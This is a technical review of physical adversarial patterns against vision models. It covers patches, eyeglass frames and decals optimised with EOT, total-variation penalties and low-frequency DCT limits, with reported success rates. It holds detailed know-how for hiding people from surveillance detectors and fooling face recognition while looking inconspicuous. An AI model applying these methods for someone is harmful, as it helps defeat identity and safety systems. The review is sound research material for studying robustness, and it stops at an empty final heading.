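# Smooth, low-frequency and natural-looking adversarial patterns in the physical world

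## Background: patches, cameras and the loss that shapes a pattern

A physical adversarial perturbation is a pattern, printed on paper, vinyl or cloth or built into an object, that makes a computer-vision system err when a camera photographs it. The most common kind is the patch, which is confined to one region, such as a sticker or a square of cardboard, where the colours are unrestricted. Researchers have used these patterns to hide people from surveillance software, and to make one classifier label a table-top as a toaster and another label a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Optimising a pattern only to fool the network tends to produce noisy, garish results. Since 2016 many researchers have therefore tried to make the patterns smoother, remove their fine detail, or make them look like ordinary pictures.

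### How an attacker makes a pattern

Nearly all of these attacks exploit the fact that neural networks are differentiable. An image classifier takes in pixel values, combines them with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs a probability for each of its labels. Because every step is a smooth calculation, one can compute, for all the pixels at once, how much a small change in each would raise or lower a chosen output. These rates of change make up the gradient. Engineers train a network by using gradients to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

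The attacker minimises the attack loss, a number that is small when the attack succeeds. If she wants a face recogniser to identify her as someone else, the loss can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that person. At each step she computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pattern $r$ and updates the pattern by $r \leftarrow r - \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) stopped after 300 such steps when making the printed adversarial eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime*.

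Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made patches to hide people from YOLOv2, an object detector, which is a network that draws boxes around objects in a picture and scores each box. They pasted a square of random pixels onto every person in a set of pedestrian photographs, ran YOLOv2, and took the highest "objectness" score, the network's estimate that a box contains any object. They then used the gradient of that score to change the square so that the score fell. Of the people YOLOv2 detected without a patch, it still detected 87% with a patch of random noise and 26% with the optimised patch. Attacking the score for the class "person" instead left 78% detected, and attacking the product of the two scores left 39%. One patch made with that last kind of loss came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 also classified it as one. So the attack loss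 influences how a patch looks even without a term for appearance.

### What the printer and the camera destroy

Unlike patches, the first adversarial images changed every pixel by an amount too small to see, usually with a cap, ε, on the change to any one pixel. This is enough when the network receives the attacker's file intact. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether such images still work after being printed and photographed, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They used an office printer and a phone held roughly straight, then cropped the photographs and gave them to Inception v3, an image classifier. They measured the destruction rate, the share of working adversarial images that stopped working after this process.

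Kurakin and colleagues' most finely tuned method takes many tiny steps towards one chosen wrong label. Between 72% and 90% of its images stopped working, depending on ε, the most that any pixel could change. Their crudest method takes a single gradient step at full size. With that method, 12.5% of images stopped working when pixels could change by 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 61% when they could change by only 2. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the many-step methods depend on exact pixel values adjusted to one another. Their simulated tests fit that explanation, since blur, noise and JPEG compression broke far more of the attacks than changes of brightness or contrast did.

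This is unsurprising, because Sharif and colleagues measured a print-and-scan error more than ten times the average change that their digital whole-face attack needed. Small changes can still survive printing, however. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked software that reads the bubbles on voting papers, using changes capped at 16 out of 255, which the researchers judged imperceptible in print. After printing and scanning, the attack still worked against some of the models. But a scanner holds the page flat and at a fixed distance. In the experiments of *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), changing only the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks.

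An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can alter a small region of an image by any amount. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) replaced part of the image with a single sticker optimised to work in any scene, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

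Large changes also lose strength when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) made patches for five objects against two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Mean confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally, and 0.90 with the same patches printed on a professional machine and photographed from half a metre. They also report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions, but this is weaker evidence than the recovery in confidence because it counts pixels that shifted by a single level. *TRAP* (2026) likewise reports that, for a robot-control model, a patch optimised only on the computer generally fails once printed. It trains a small network on a photographed colour chart to predict how the colours will shift.

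### The general objective

The standard remedy is to include the disturbances in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues called this expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The attacker optimises a pattern for its average effect over random changes of scale, angle, light and position, drawing new random changes at every step. For flat images, they varied the scale from 0.9 to 1.4 and the rotation by up to 22.5° either way, with slight changes to brightness and noise. Over 1,000 images, each tested under 1,000 random changes, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. For solid objects, they also simulated viewpoint and printing error. Of 100 photographs of their printed turtle, Inception v3 classified 82 as "rifle", 2 as a turtle and 16 as something else.

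Athalye and colleagues note that EOT generally has to change an object more to cover a wider range of conditions, and that it guarantees nothing about conditions outside the chosen range.

With terms for appearance added, the objective behind most of the attacks in this field is

$$\delta^{\star}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L_{\text{attack}}\big(f(A(x,\delta,t))\big)\Big]+\sum_j w_j\,L_j(\delta)$$

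Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ a photograph from a training set and $t$ a random transformation. $A$ pastes the transformed pattern into the photograph, $f$ is the network under attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over photographs and transformations. Each $L_j$ measures an unwanted property of the pattern, such as roughness, colours that a printer cannot make, or distance from a reference picture. The weight $w_j$ sets how much attack strength the optimiser will give up to reduce $L_j$. Thys and colleagues used two such terms, one for roughness and one for unprintable colours, and found the weights by trial. If every weight is zero and there are no other constraints, the result is an unconstrained patch.

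A weighted term only discourages a property, but an attacker can also forbid it by forcing the pattern back into a permitted set before each use. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) does both for decals on vehicle roofs seen from a drone. Its constraint sets are nested, starting with free pixels and adding in turn a limit on fine detail, a penalty on roughness that spares the edges of a reference design, a fixed palette, and closeness to the design itself. Instead of changing pixels directly, other attackers adjust the latent code, the small set of numbers from which a trained image generator produces a picture, so they can only use pictures the generator can make.

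### Scoring an attack

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal. For attacks that hide objects, Shrestha and colleagues count only the objects that the network finds in the clean image. They also subtract the rate for a plain decal of the same size, so that the pattern isn't credited with an effect any sticker would have. In their rendered aerial images, one optimised decal made DeepLabv3-R101, a network that labels every pixel, miss 76.8% of vehicles, compared with 17.3% for the plain decal. For the detector FCOS, the figures were 5.3% and 4.9%.

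Average precision (AP) scores a detector from 0 to 100, and a lower score means a stronger attack. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence needed to report a box raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) used patches made on the detector YOLOv9 to bring its mean AP, an average over several strictness settings for the boxes, down to 6.95 on pedestrian photographs. A drop in AP also needs a control, so *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), whose patterns consist of coloured cells, measured the drop against random cells in the same colours.

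A white-box attack is tested on the same model that the attacker optimised it on, with full access to the weights. A transfer attack is tested on a different model, and papers often call it "black-box". The gap between the two can be wide: Thys and colleagues found that their YOLOv2 patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Researchers were still making patches on YOLOv2 in July 2026. *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on roadside pedestrian detectors, used YOLOv2 because it was the only target that the released code and patches of all the earlier attacks had in common. Its patch reached an ASR of about 90% on that model, and YOLOv8, v10 and v12 needed separate tests. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model the patch was optimised on and which it was tested on.

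### Smooth, low-frequency, natural, inconspicuous

These four words name different properties, though papers on stealthy patches often use them interchangeably. Two describe the pixels, and the other two depend on how people see the patch.

Spatial frequency is how many times a pattern repeats across a given width. A patch 200 pixels wide with ten dark and ten light stripes has a frequency of 10 cycles per patch, or 0.05 cycles per pixel. The finest stripes a pixel grid can hold, one pixel dark and one light, have 0.5 cycles per pixel. If a camera moves away until the patch is only 40 pixels wide in the photograph, the patch still has 10 cycles across it but now has 0.25 per camera pixel, which is much closer to the point where the stripes blur into grey. Any picture can be written as a sum of stripes of various widths, directions and strengths. In a low-frequency pattern, the broad stripes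 carry nearly all the contrast.

A smooth pattern is one whose neighbouring pixels differ little. The usual measure is total variation (TV), the sum of the sizes of those differences over the image. Smoothness and low frequency often go together, but not always. In a row of 200 pixels with brightness measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a slow wave that goes from black to white and back ten times has a TV of 20. One-pixel stripes that alternate by a barely visible 0.01 have a TV of only about 2, although their frequency is the highest possible. Flat areas of colour with crisp borders also have a low TV, even though crisp borders contain high frequencies.

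A pattern is natural if people judge it to be an ordinary image or an ordinary part of its scene. Sharif and colleagues define an attack as inconspicuous if neither a person at the scene nor one watching the camera feed would notice that it is taking place. A pattern can meet this definition by being invisible or by being visible but unremarkable. Stealth is a broader term that also includes evading software that looks for patches.

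A smooth, low-frequency pattern does not necessarily look natural. A blurred neon blob on a jacket, for example, would make people stare. Natural-looking patterns can also contain high frequencies. A photograph of gravel is all fine, sharp detail, and a strong smoothness penalty would remove what makes it look like gravel. The stripes on an ordinary pinstriped shirt are high in frequency at any distance where they are only a pixel or two wide. Whether a pattern looks natural also depends on where it appears. A cartoon dog is a normal picture but is out of place on a road sign, so someone who rates it alone on a screen would accept it, while a driver might not. The meaning of a naturalness rating therefore depends on whether people judge the image alone or in its scene.

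People can disagree about whether the same object is conspicuous. Sharif and colleagues presented their adversarial eyeglass frames as inconspicuous, but the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calls the patterns on them strange and conspicuous. Brown and colleagues suggested instead that people who notice a patch may take it for art. They optimized one to resemble a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign and found that it kept much of its ability to fool classifiers, but they did not test it on people.

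### Two reasons, two kinds of evidence

Researchers give two reasons for constraining a pattern in these ways. First, a camera is unlikely to record extreme differences between adjacent pixels, so a pattern that relies on them may not work in a photograph. Second, natural images mostly change gradually, so a gradual pattern should look less suspicious to people. Sharif and colleagues gave both reasons for a single smoothness penalty, and later work has continued to give them together.

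The claim that a pattern survives in the physical world and the claim that people don't notice it need separate evidence. Testing survival requires printing the pattern, photographing it under varied conditions and comparing it with a control of the same size. Testing whether it is noticed requires people to look at it where it will be used. Success on one test does not imply success on the other, and the two aims may even conflict. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes physical attacks as often conspicuous because they must keep working through changes of light, pose and distance. The survey of earlier attacks in *AdvScene* (2026) treats robustness to such changes as the central challenge and stealth as a parallel line of work.

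Even carefully constrained patterns may have little evidence that they work once printed. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decals to scale, fixed them to die-cast model vehicles and recorded no successes. The trial was so small that the true success rate could still have been as high as 13.3%, and their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the simulated attack. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well, but gave no rate. Their patch was also conspicuous, since a 40 cm sheet of cardboard held in front of the body is hard to overlook whatever is printed on it. Biton and colleagues found the opposite problem with a patch from the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch method, which searches inside an image generator for patterns that look like ordinary pictures. The patch cut Faster R-CNN's confidence in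 a cup from 1.0 to 0.4 when pasted in digitally, but left it at 1.0 when printed and stuck on. This was only one patch on one cup, but it shows that a natural-looking pattern can still fail once printed.

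## Total variation: penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

A simple way to smooth an adversarial pattern is to add its total variation (TV) to the loss, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi used this term in 2015 to reconstruct images from a network's internal representations. Many noisy images can produce nearly the same representation, and the term steered the search towards images whose pixel values change gradually. Sharif and colleagues introduced it to physical attacks a year later, with their eyeglass frames.

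### The eyeglass frames

To make a face recogniser take the wearer for a chosen person $t$, Sharif and colleagues solved

$$\arg\min_{r}\;\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\text{softmaxloss}(x+r,\,c_t)\Big)+\kappa_1\,TV(r)+\kappa_2\,NPS(r)$$

Here $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, $r$ is the pattern on the frames, and the first term falls as the network gives $t$ a higher probability for each photograph. NPS, the non-printability score, compares each pixel with 30 colours the printer can reproduce and multiplies the 30 distances, so a pixel that matches any of the colours scores zero. The weights were $\kappa_1=0.15$ and $\kappa_2=0.25$. For dodging, where the wearer only wants to avoid recognition, minimising the first term instead lowers the probability of the wearer's own identity.

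The TV term was meant to make the pattern easier for a camera to capture and natural-looking enough that the wearer could plausibly deny an attack. Sharif and colleagues measured an average print-and-scan error of 22.9 per pixel, with a standard deviation of 38.2, compared with an average change of 1.7 in their digital attack on the whole face. This explains why they abandoned faint changes to the face and put strong colours on a small area, about 6.5% of the image. The average error does not show that smoothness helps, because it combines errors at sharp transitions with colour errors elsewhere.

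For the physical test, three of the researchers wore printed frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera, and posed for 30 to 50 photographs per session. One target network recognised 10 people and the other 143. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of photographs. The lowest rate, 80%, came from a wearer who could not dodge the smaller network until he switched to larger, more conspicuous frames covering 10% of the image. Impersonation succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs for four of the six pairings of wearer and target, but in about 16% for the attempts to pass as Colin Powell and Clive Owen. When the networks accepted only confident matches, the success rate fell to zero for those two pairings and ranged from 48% to 100% for the other four.

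Sharif and colleagues did not print frames made without the TV term, so their results cannot show what it contributed. The frames they did print also benefited from the printability term, a correction for the printer's colours, optimisation over many photographs, and random shifts of up to three pixels and four degrees at every step. Any of these could account for much of the success.

### What the penalty measures

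Sharif and colleagues used the square-root form of TV. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, let $v_{i,j}$ be the difference from the pixel below and $h_{i,j}$ the difference from the pixel to the right. This form combines the two as one would find the length of a diagonal, then adds up the results:

$$TV_{\text{root}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{i,j}^2+h_{i,j}^2}$$

Other attacks leave out the root:

$$TV_{\text{sq}}=\sum_{i,j}\big(v_{i,j}^2+h_{i,j}^2\big)$$

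The two forms favour different patterns, as a 4 × 4 pixel grid shows. Let 0 be black and 1 white, and sum over the nine pixels that have both a right and a lower neighbour. In a checkerboard, each of the nine differs from both neighbours by 1 and contributes $\sqrt{2}$, for a total of 12.73. If the left two columns are black and the right two white, only the three pixels just left of the step contribute, 1 each, for a total of 3. A ramp that rises across the columns through 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 also totals 3, because each of the nine pixels contributes 1/3.

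| Pattern (4 × 4 pixels) | Square-root form | Squared form |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 12.73 | 18 |
| One white pixel near the centre, on black | 3.41 | 4 |
| Single step from black to white | 3 | 3 |
| Even ramp from black to white | 3 | 1 |

Both forms penalise fine detail. One stray pixel gets a higher penalty than dividing the whole grid into a black half and a white half. The square-root form gives the step and the ramp the same score, because along a row that only gets brighter it adds up to the total rise, however the rise is spread out. The squared form gives a rise of 1 a penalty of 1 if it happens in a single jump, but only $n\times(1/n)^2=1/n$ if it is spread over $n$ equal steps. It therefore encourages the optimiser to turn edges into slopes.

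The square-root form also tends to produce flat blocks of colour. If two neighbouring pixels differ by $d$, with no other differences around them, the square-root penalty falls at a constant rate as $d$ shrinks, so it keeps pushing until the difference is gone. The squared penalty falls at a rate of $2d$, so its push weakens as $d$ gets smaller. The square-root form therefore removes slight variations but leaves large jumps wherever the attack gains enough from them, which can give the patch crisp borders between flat areas.

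### What the weight does

The weight on the TV term decides how much detail the attack can afford. Suppose, as a simplification, that the attack loss falls by $a$ for each pixel and each unit of contrast that the attacker adds. A square block with sides of $s$ pixels and contrast $c$ then lowers the attack loss by $acs^2$. Its border is about $4s$ pixels long, so it raises the square-root penalty, multiplied by the weight $w$, by about $4wcs$. Adding the block is worthwhile only if

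$$acs^2>4wcs,\quad\text{that is,}\quad s>\frac{4w}{a}$$

The contrast cancels out, so the weight sets a minimum size for the details in the pattern, and doubling the weight doubles that size. If the penalty is squared and the borders are sharp, the penalty is about $4wc^2s$ instead and the best contrast is $c=as/(8w)$, so small blocks become faint but do not vanish. Real attack losses are less regular than this, but the calculation explains why a larger weight gives broader shapes.

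If the weight is high enough, the minimum size exceeds the patch and the best pattern is a single colour, which has zero TV and is no more effective than a plain sticker. Milder over-smoothing removes some details that the attack needs and leaves others. Sharif and colleagues began their optimisation with frames of one solid colour, where TV is already at its minimum, so the penalty resisted any change away from that colour from the first step.

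An attacker can't copy a TV weight directly from another paper. Sharif and colleagues summed the attack loss over all the wearer's photographs but added the TV term only once, so with 30 photographs their weight of 0.15 amounts to 0.005 per photograph. *Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) used a weight of 9, but on a squared penalty and alongside an average of a detector's confidence scores. The right weight also depends on resolution, because TV is a sum over pixels. Going from a 4 × 4 grid to an 8 × 8 grid raises the checkerboard's TV from 12.73 to 69.3, but the single step's only from 3 to 7.

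Finding a good weight takes repeated runs. Sharif and colleagues needed about 53 seconds per step with 30 photographs on a laptop, or 4.4 hours for a full run of 300 steps. They wrote that such long runs ruled out a broad search, and that they kept values that worked in practice.

### Modified penalties

Later attacks still penalised differences between neighbouring pixels but changed where, or how strongly, the penalty applies. In *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022) objected that ordinary TV restricts every pixel from the start of the optimisation and prevents a patch from containing a small smooth region whose colour differs greatly from its surroundings.

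Their version measures how far each pixel has moved from a reference value and compares that with a threshold. It charges for the difference between two neighbours only if both have passed the threshold:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j})^2M_{i+1,j}M_{i,j}+(p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j})^2M_{i,j+1}M_{i,j}}$$

Here $p_{i,j}$ is the pixel's distance from its reference value, and $M_{i,j}$ is 1 if that distance reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Early in the optimisation, few pixels have moved far, so the penalty has little effect. Later it smooths the inside of each changed region but does not penalise the border between changed and unchanged regions. In the 4 × 4 example, with a reference value of 0 and a threshold of 0.5, the penalty for the step from black to white falls from 3 to 0.

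However, the formula also gives a penalty of zero to the checkerboard, the roughest possible pattern. No white pixel there has a white neighbour beside, above or below it, so every term contains a zero. The optimiser seems not to have produced such patterns in practice. Singh and colleagues measured the ordinary square-root TV of their finished images, which averaged 39.3 with no penalty, 19.4 with ordinary TV and 20.9 with the new version.

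Lian and colleagues attack detectors by changing only the background behind an object. To make one pattern work on several detectors, they divide it into a grid of tiles, for instance 4 × 4, and optimise alternate tiles against different networks. Ordinary squared TV left the seams between tiles visible, so they multiplied the penalty near each seam by a weight that rises as the pixels get closer. The weight is 1 more than $\delta$ pixels from the seam, roughly $\delta$ divided by the distance within that range, and $\delta$ on the seam. If $\delta$ is 4, pixels three, two, one and zero steps from the seam have weights of about 1.3, 2, 4 and 4.

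Lian and colleagues report that this still left the pattern smooth in only one direction, and that they solved the problem by adding each difference a second time with its sign reversed. But $(a-b)^2$ equals $(b-a)^2$, so the formula they print is exactly twice the previous one and can only double the weight. If the pattern did become smoother in both directions, the cause was the larger weight or something in their code that is missing from the formula.

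The attack TriPatch, from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, adds a safeguard against over-smoothing. Its appearance term is

$$L_{\text{app}}=(\mu_p-0.5)^2+\max(0,\,\sigma_{\min}-\sigma_p)+\lambda_{\text{smooth}}\lVert\nabla p\rVert_2^2$$

The first part keeps the patch's average value $\mu_p$ near the middle of the range, because extreme brightness is hard to print and can look unnatural. The middle part is the safeguard, which adds a penalty whenever the standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of the whole patch falls below $\sigma_{\min}$. The last part is a squared smoothness penalty.

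This floor is weaker than it looks, because TriPatch computes the spread over all positions and all three colour channels together. A plain yellow patch, with red and green at 1 and blue at 0, has a standard deviation of 0.47 although every pixel is the same, so it would satisfy any floor up to that value with a smoothness penalty of zero. The floor does rule out a plain grey patch, but for coloured patches the attack loss still has to preserve a pattern. The researchers removed and reweighted TriPatch's three attack losses to test their contribution, but did not do the same for the appearance term. The low detection scores therefore don't show whether the floor or the smoothing helped.

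### Testing the penalty itself

Lian and colleagues tested what the penalty contributes to their background attack by making the pattern with and without it. They showed each version on an LED screen, by default with a cola bottle in front of it, filmed the scene, and measured the share of frames in which the detector YOLOv5 found the object. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, YOLOv5 found it in 57.3% of frames without the smoothness penalty and in none with it. The gap held at every threshold they tried. At 0.15, the most lenient, the detection rate was 76.2% without the penalty and 0% with it, and at 0.55 it was 18.5% and 0%.

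This is a large effect, but it was measured on a screen, so it does not show how the penalty would affect a printed pattern. The test also does not show how much smoothing was needed, because the smooth pattern scored zero throughout. A much lighter penalty might have worked as well.

Singh and colleagues compared attacks with no penalty, with ordinary TV and with their thresholded version, keeping the other settings identical. They targeted a face recognition system that stores printed photographs, such as one that checks identity documents. They altered an eyeglass-shaped area in a photograph of one person so that the system would match it to someone else, then printed the whole photograph. They photographed each print under two brightness levels and two colours of white light while moving the camera through an arc of about 45°, which left around 20 usable pictures of each print. For four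 ways of generating the images, the table gives the success rate in print of those that had already succeeded digitally.

| Penalty | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 31.5% | 30.4% |
| Ordinary TV | 25.0% | 34.5% | 44.7% | 37.9% | 35.5% |
| Thresholded | 32.0% | 43.2% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 39.1% |

Ordinary TV raised the rate by 5 points on average, but nearly all of the gain came from the third and fourth methods, and the first two gained a point or less. Singh and colleagues printed only ten images for each combination of settings, so small differences in this table mean little. The thresholded penalty beat no penalty in all four columns and ordinary TV in three.

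The table also leaves out attacks that failed before printing, and ordinary TV produced more of those. Singh and colleagues found that it lowered digital success even on the networks they had optimised against, while their own penalty hardly did. In digital transfer attacks, those with their penalty succeeded 2.88 times as often as those with ordinary TV and 1.80 times as often as those with no penalty, so ordinary TV had cut transfer success by more than a third ($1.80/2.88=0.625$). If the table's survival rates applied to those attacks too, ordinary TV would have lowered the overall share that worked in print by about a quarter ($0.625\times1.17\approx0.73$), even though it made digitally successful patterns more likely to survive printing.

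Neither comparison varies the weight. Singh and colleagues may have set it too high for ordinary TV. If so, a lower weight would have closed part of the gap to their own method. Their result is stronger evidence that the penalty can weaken an attack than that their version is the best remedy.

### Enlarging a coarse pattern

An attacker can also get a smooth pattern without a penalty. When Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++, a commercial recogniser whose internals they could not see, their objective had no TV term. Instead, they started the search from 25 randomly generated pairs of frames with smooth colour variations. All four of the impersonations they tried succeeded, but they did not print the resulting frames.

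Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, smoothed their patch, a 25 by 30 pixel rectangle placed on the face, at every step of the optimisation. Each time, they first halved its width and height, either by scaling it down or by averaging groups of neighbouring pixels. They then enlarged it to its original size by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest coarse ones.

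On the 4 × 4 grid, averaging the checkerboard in groups of four pixels turns it into uniform grey, and enlarging it doesn't bring the pattern back. The sharp step from black to white becomes a slope, with values of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 across each row. Unlike with a penalty, the attacker has no weight to tune, and the attack loss cannot restore fine detail, however useful it would be. The coarse grid cannot hold stripes finer than about 0.25 cycles per original pixel, half the limit of the full grid, so the method is close to a direct limit on frequency.

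Wei and colleagues also had a different reason for smoothing from Sharif and colleagues, who were concerned about camera noise. A pattern optimised pixel by pixel depends on its exact position, and no one can stick a patch on a face that precisely. Wei and colleagues expected a smoother pattern to keep working when it is a few pixels out of place.

They printed the patches on photo paper and filmed people wearing them. When the wearer faced the camera, dodging succeeded in 100% of frames against FaceNet, 75% against ArcFace34, 62% against CosFace50 and 33% against a commercial service. They also tried a total variation loss and judged it less effective than shrinking and enlarging, but gave no figures for that comparison.

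## Low-frequency restrictions: limiting how fast a pattern may vary

Wei, Guo and colleagues removed fine detail from their patches by shrinking and then enlarging them. An attacker can also remove it directly by writing the pattern as a sum of waves and using only the low-frequency ones. Most of the evidence for this method comes from digital attacks from 2018 and 2019, which made faint changes to whole images and involved no printer or camera.

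### A pattern as a sum of waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which the JPEG image format uses, rewrites a row of $d$ pixels as a weighted sum of $d$ cosine waves. At pixel $i$, wave number $j$ has the value

$$\phi_d(i,j)=\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\left(i+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)j\right]$$

with both numbers counted from 0. Wave 0 is constant, wave 1 changes once from bright to dark across the row, and wave $j$ completes $j/2$ cycles. In an image the waves run along both axes, and the weight of each pair of waves, its coefficient, is

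$$V_{a,b}=N_a N_b\sum_{m,n}X_{m,n}\,\phi_d(m,a)\,\phi_d(n,b)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $a$ and $b$ index the two waves, and the sum runs over every pixel, in row $m$ and column $n$. The scaling factor $N_j$ is $\sqrt{1/d}$ for $j=0$ and $\sqrt{2/d}$ otherwise. The coefficients fill a grid the same size as the image, with those for the slowest waves in the top-left corner. Multiplying every wave by its coefficient and adding the results restores the image exactly.

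A row of four pixels that steps from black to white, with values 0, 0, 1, 1, has the coefficients 1, −0.92, 0 and 0.38. Without the two faster waves, the row becomes −0.10, 0.25, 0.75, 1.10, so the step becomes a slope. The end values are outside the valid pixel range. Clipping them to 0 and 1 gives the same row as shrinking and enlarging did, but it also restores a little of the faster waves.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) lets the attacker change only the top-left $rd \times rd$ square of the perturbation's discrete cosine transform coefficients, where $d$ is the image's width in pixels, and sets the rest to zero. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 adjustable numbers. If $r=1/8$, the square measures 28 × 28 and leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352, one sixty-fourth as many. The fastest remaining wave completes 13.5 cycles across the image,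 or about 0.06 cycles per pixel, so its light and dark stripes are each about eight pixels wide.

To optimise these 2,352 numbers, the attacker inverts the DCT to get a perturbation, adds it to the image and computes the gradient for every pixel. The gradient for the coefficients is the DCT of the pixel gradient, so she keeps only its top-left corner. An attacker without access to gradients can fill the corner with random numbers and apply the inverse DCT to get random smooth blotches to try.

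### Other ways to favour slow patterns

Some attackers filter the gradient instead of the pattern. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, mention an entry that won a 2018 attack competition by blurring the gradient at every step. This does not strictly limit the pattern to low frequencies, because many attacks use only the sign of the gradient and move each pixel a full step up or down. The sign of a smooth gradient forms flat regions with sharp borders, and those borders contain high frequencies.

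Perlin noise, which computer-graphics artists use to make textures such as clouds, produces random patterns that already vary slowly across the image. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) used it in place of the noise that attackers without access to gradients usually try, in which each pixel gets an independent random value. They reasoned that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to have similar colours, and that many defences work by filtering out fine noise.

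A gentler method gives each frequency band a weight and learns the weights along with the pattern, so the optimiser can weaken a band without removing it. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applied this to patches.

### How a band limit differs from total variation

A TV penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, whereas a band limit excludes all frequencies above a cutoff. The attacker can keep a sharp edge under the square-root form of TV if it helps the attack enough, but a band limit always turns the edge into a slope.

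Total variation (TV) penalises strong contrast even in patterns that vary slowly. A broad wave that swings from black to white has ten times the TV of the same wave at a tenth of the contrast. A band limit allows both, so the attacker can use the full range of colours as long as they change gradually. It also removes faint one-pixel stripes, which TV barely penalises. The result is soft blobs that may be very bright, rather than the flat areas with borders that TV favours.

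The band limit is also easier to carry over to another resolution than a total-variation weight. An attacker can allow 13.5 cycles across a patch whether she stores it at 200 or 1,000 pixels, but she would need to adjust the weight.

### Searching among slow waves

Guo and colleagues suspected that a random perturbation is more likely to fool a network if it varies slowly. They added random noise of a fixed overall size to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and classified them with the network ResNet-50. Noise limited to the lowest eighth of frequencies along each axis changed the most labels, and noise from the full set of frequencies changed the fewest.

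They then ran a white-box attack, with and without the restriction, to find the smallest change that fools the network. The last column of the table is the square root of the average squared change.

| Frequencies kept per axis | Numbers to optimise | Success rate | Typical change per pixel (scale 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
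| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

A sixty-fourth of the numbers is thus enough to fool the network every time, though the changes must be larger. With fewer numbers, the attack begins to fail.

The restriction helped more when the attacker could only submit images and read the label. The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. To bring the typical change down to about 8 out of 255, the ordinary version needed a median of 4,020 queries and the low-frequency version 1,128. Guo and colleagues also fixed one of the step sizes in the low-frequency version, which halved the number of queries per step, so part of this saving is unrelated to frequency. If the fixed step size accounts for a factor of 2, the low-frequency restriction accounts for about 1.8. A second attack, which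 estimates gradients from the network's scores, needed 12,444 queries with the restriction and 22,389 without it, also a factor of about 1.8.

The low-frequency boundary attack also succeeded against two simple defences, JPEG compression and reducing each colour to 3 bits. It brought the typical change down to about 8 out of 255 against both, without knowing which defence was in place. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either in 30,000 queries.

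Brunner and colleagues found a similar benefit from Perlin noise when the attacker had to make the model output a specific wrong label. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 images with up to 15,000 queries each, and counted an attack as successful if the total change stayed below a fixed limit. The ordinary boundary attack succeeded on 33% of the images and the Perlin version on 57%. Concentrating the changes where the starting image and the original differed most raised the success rate to 44% on its own and to 80% when combined with Perlin noise.

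They also entered a much cruder attack in a 2018 competition, where it was tested against the five strongest defended models. It tried 1,000 random changes per image and kept the smallest one that worked. The median size of that change was 11.15 with independent noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise.

### Fewer numbers or slower waves

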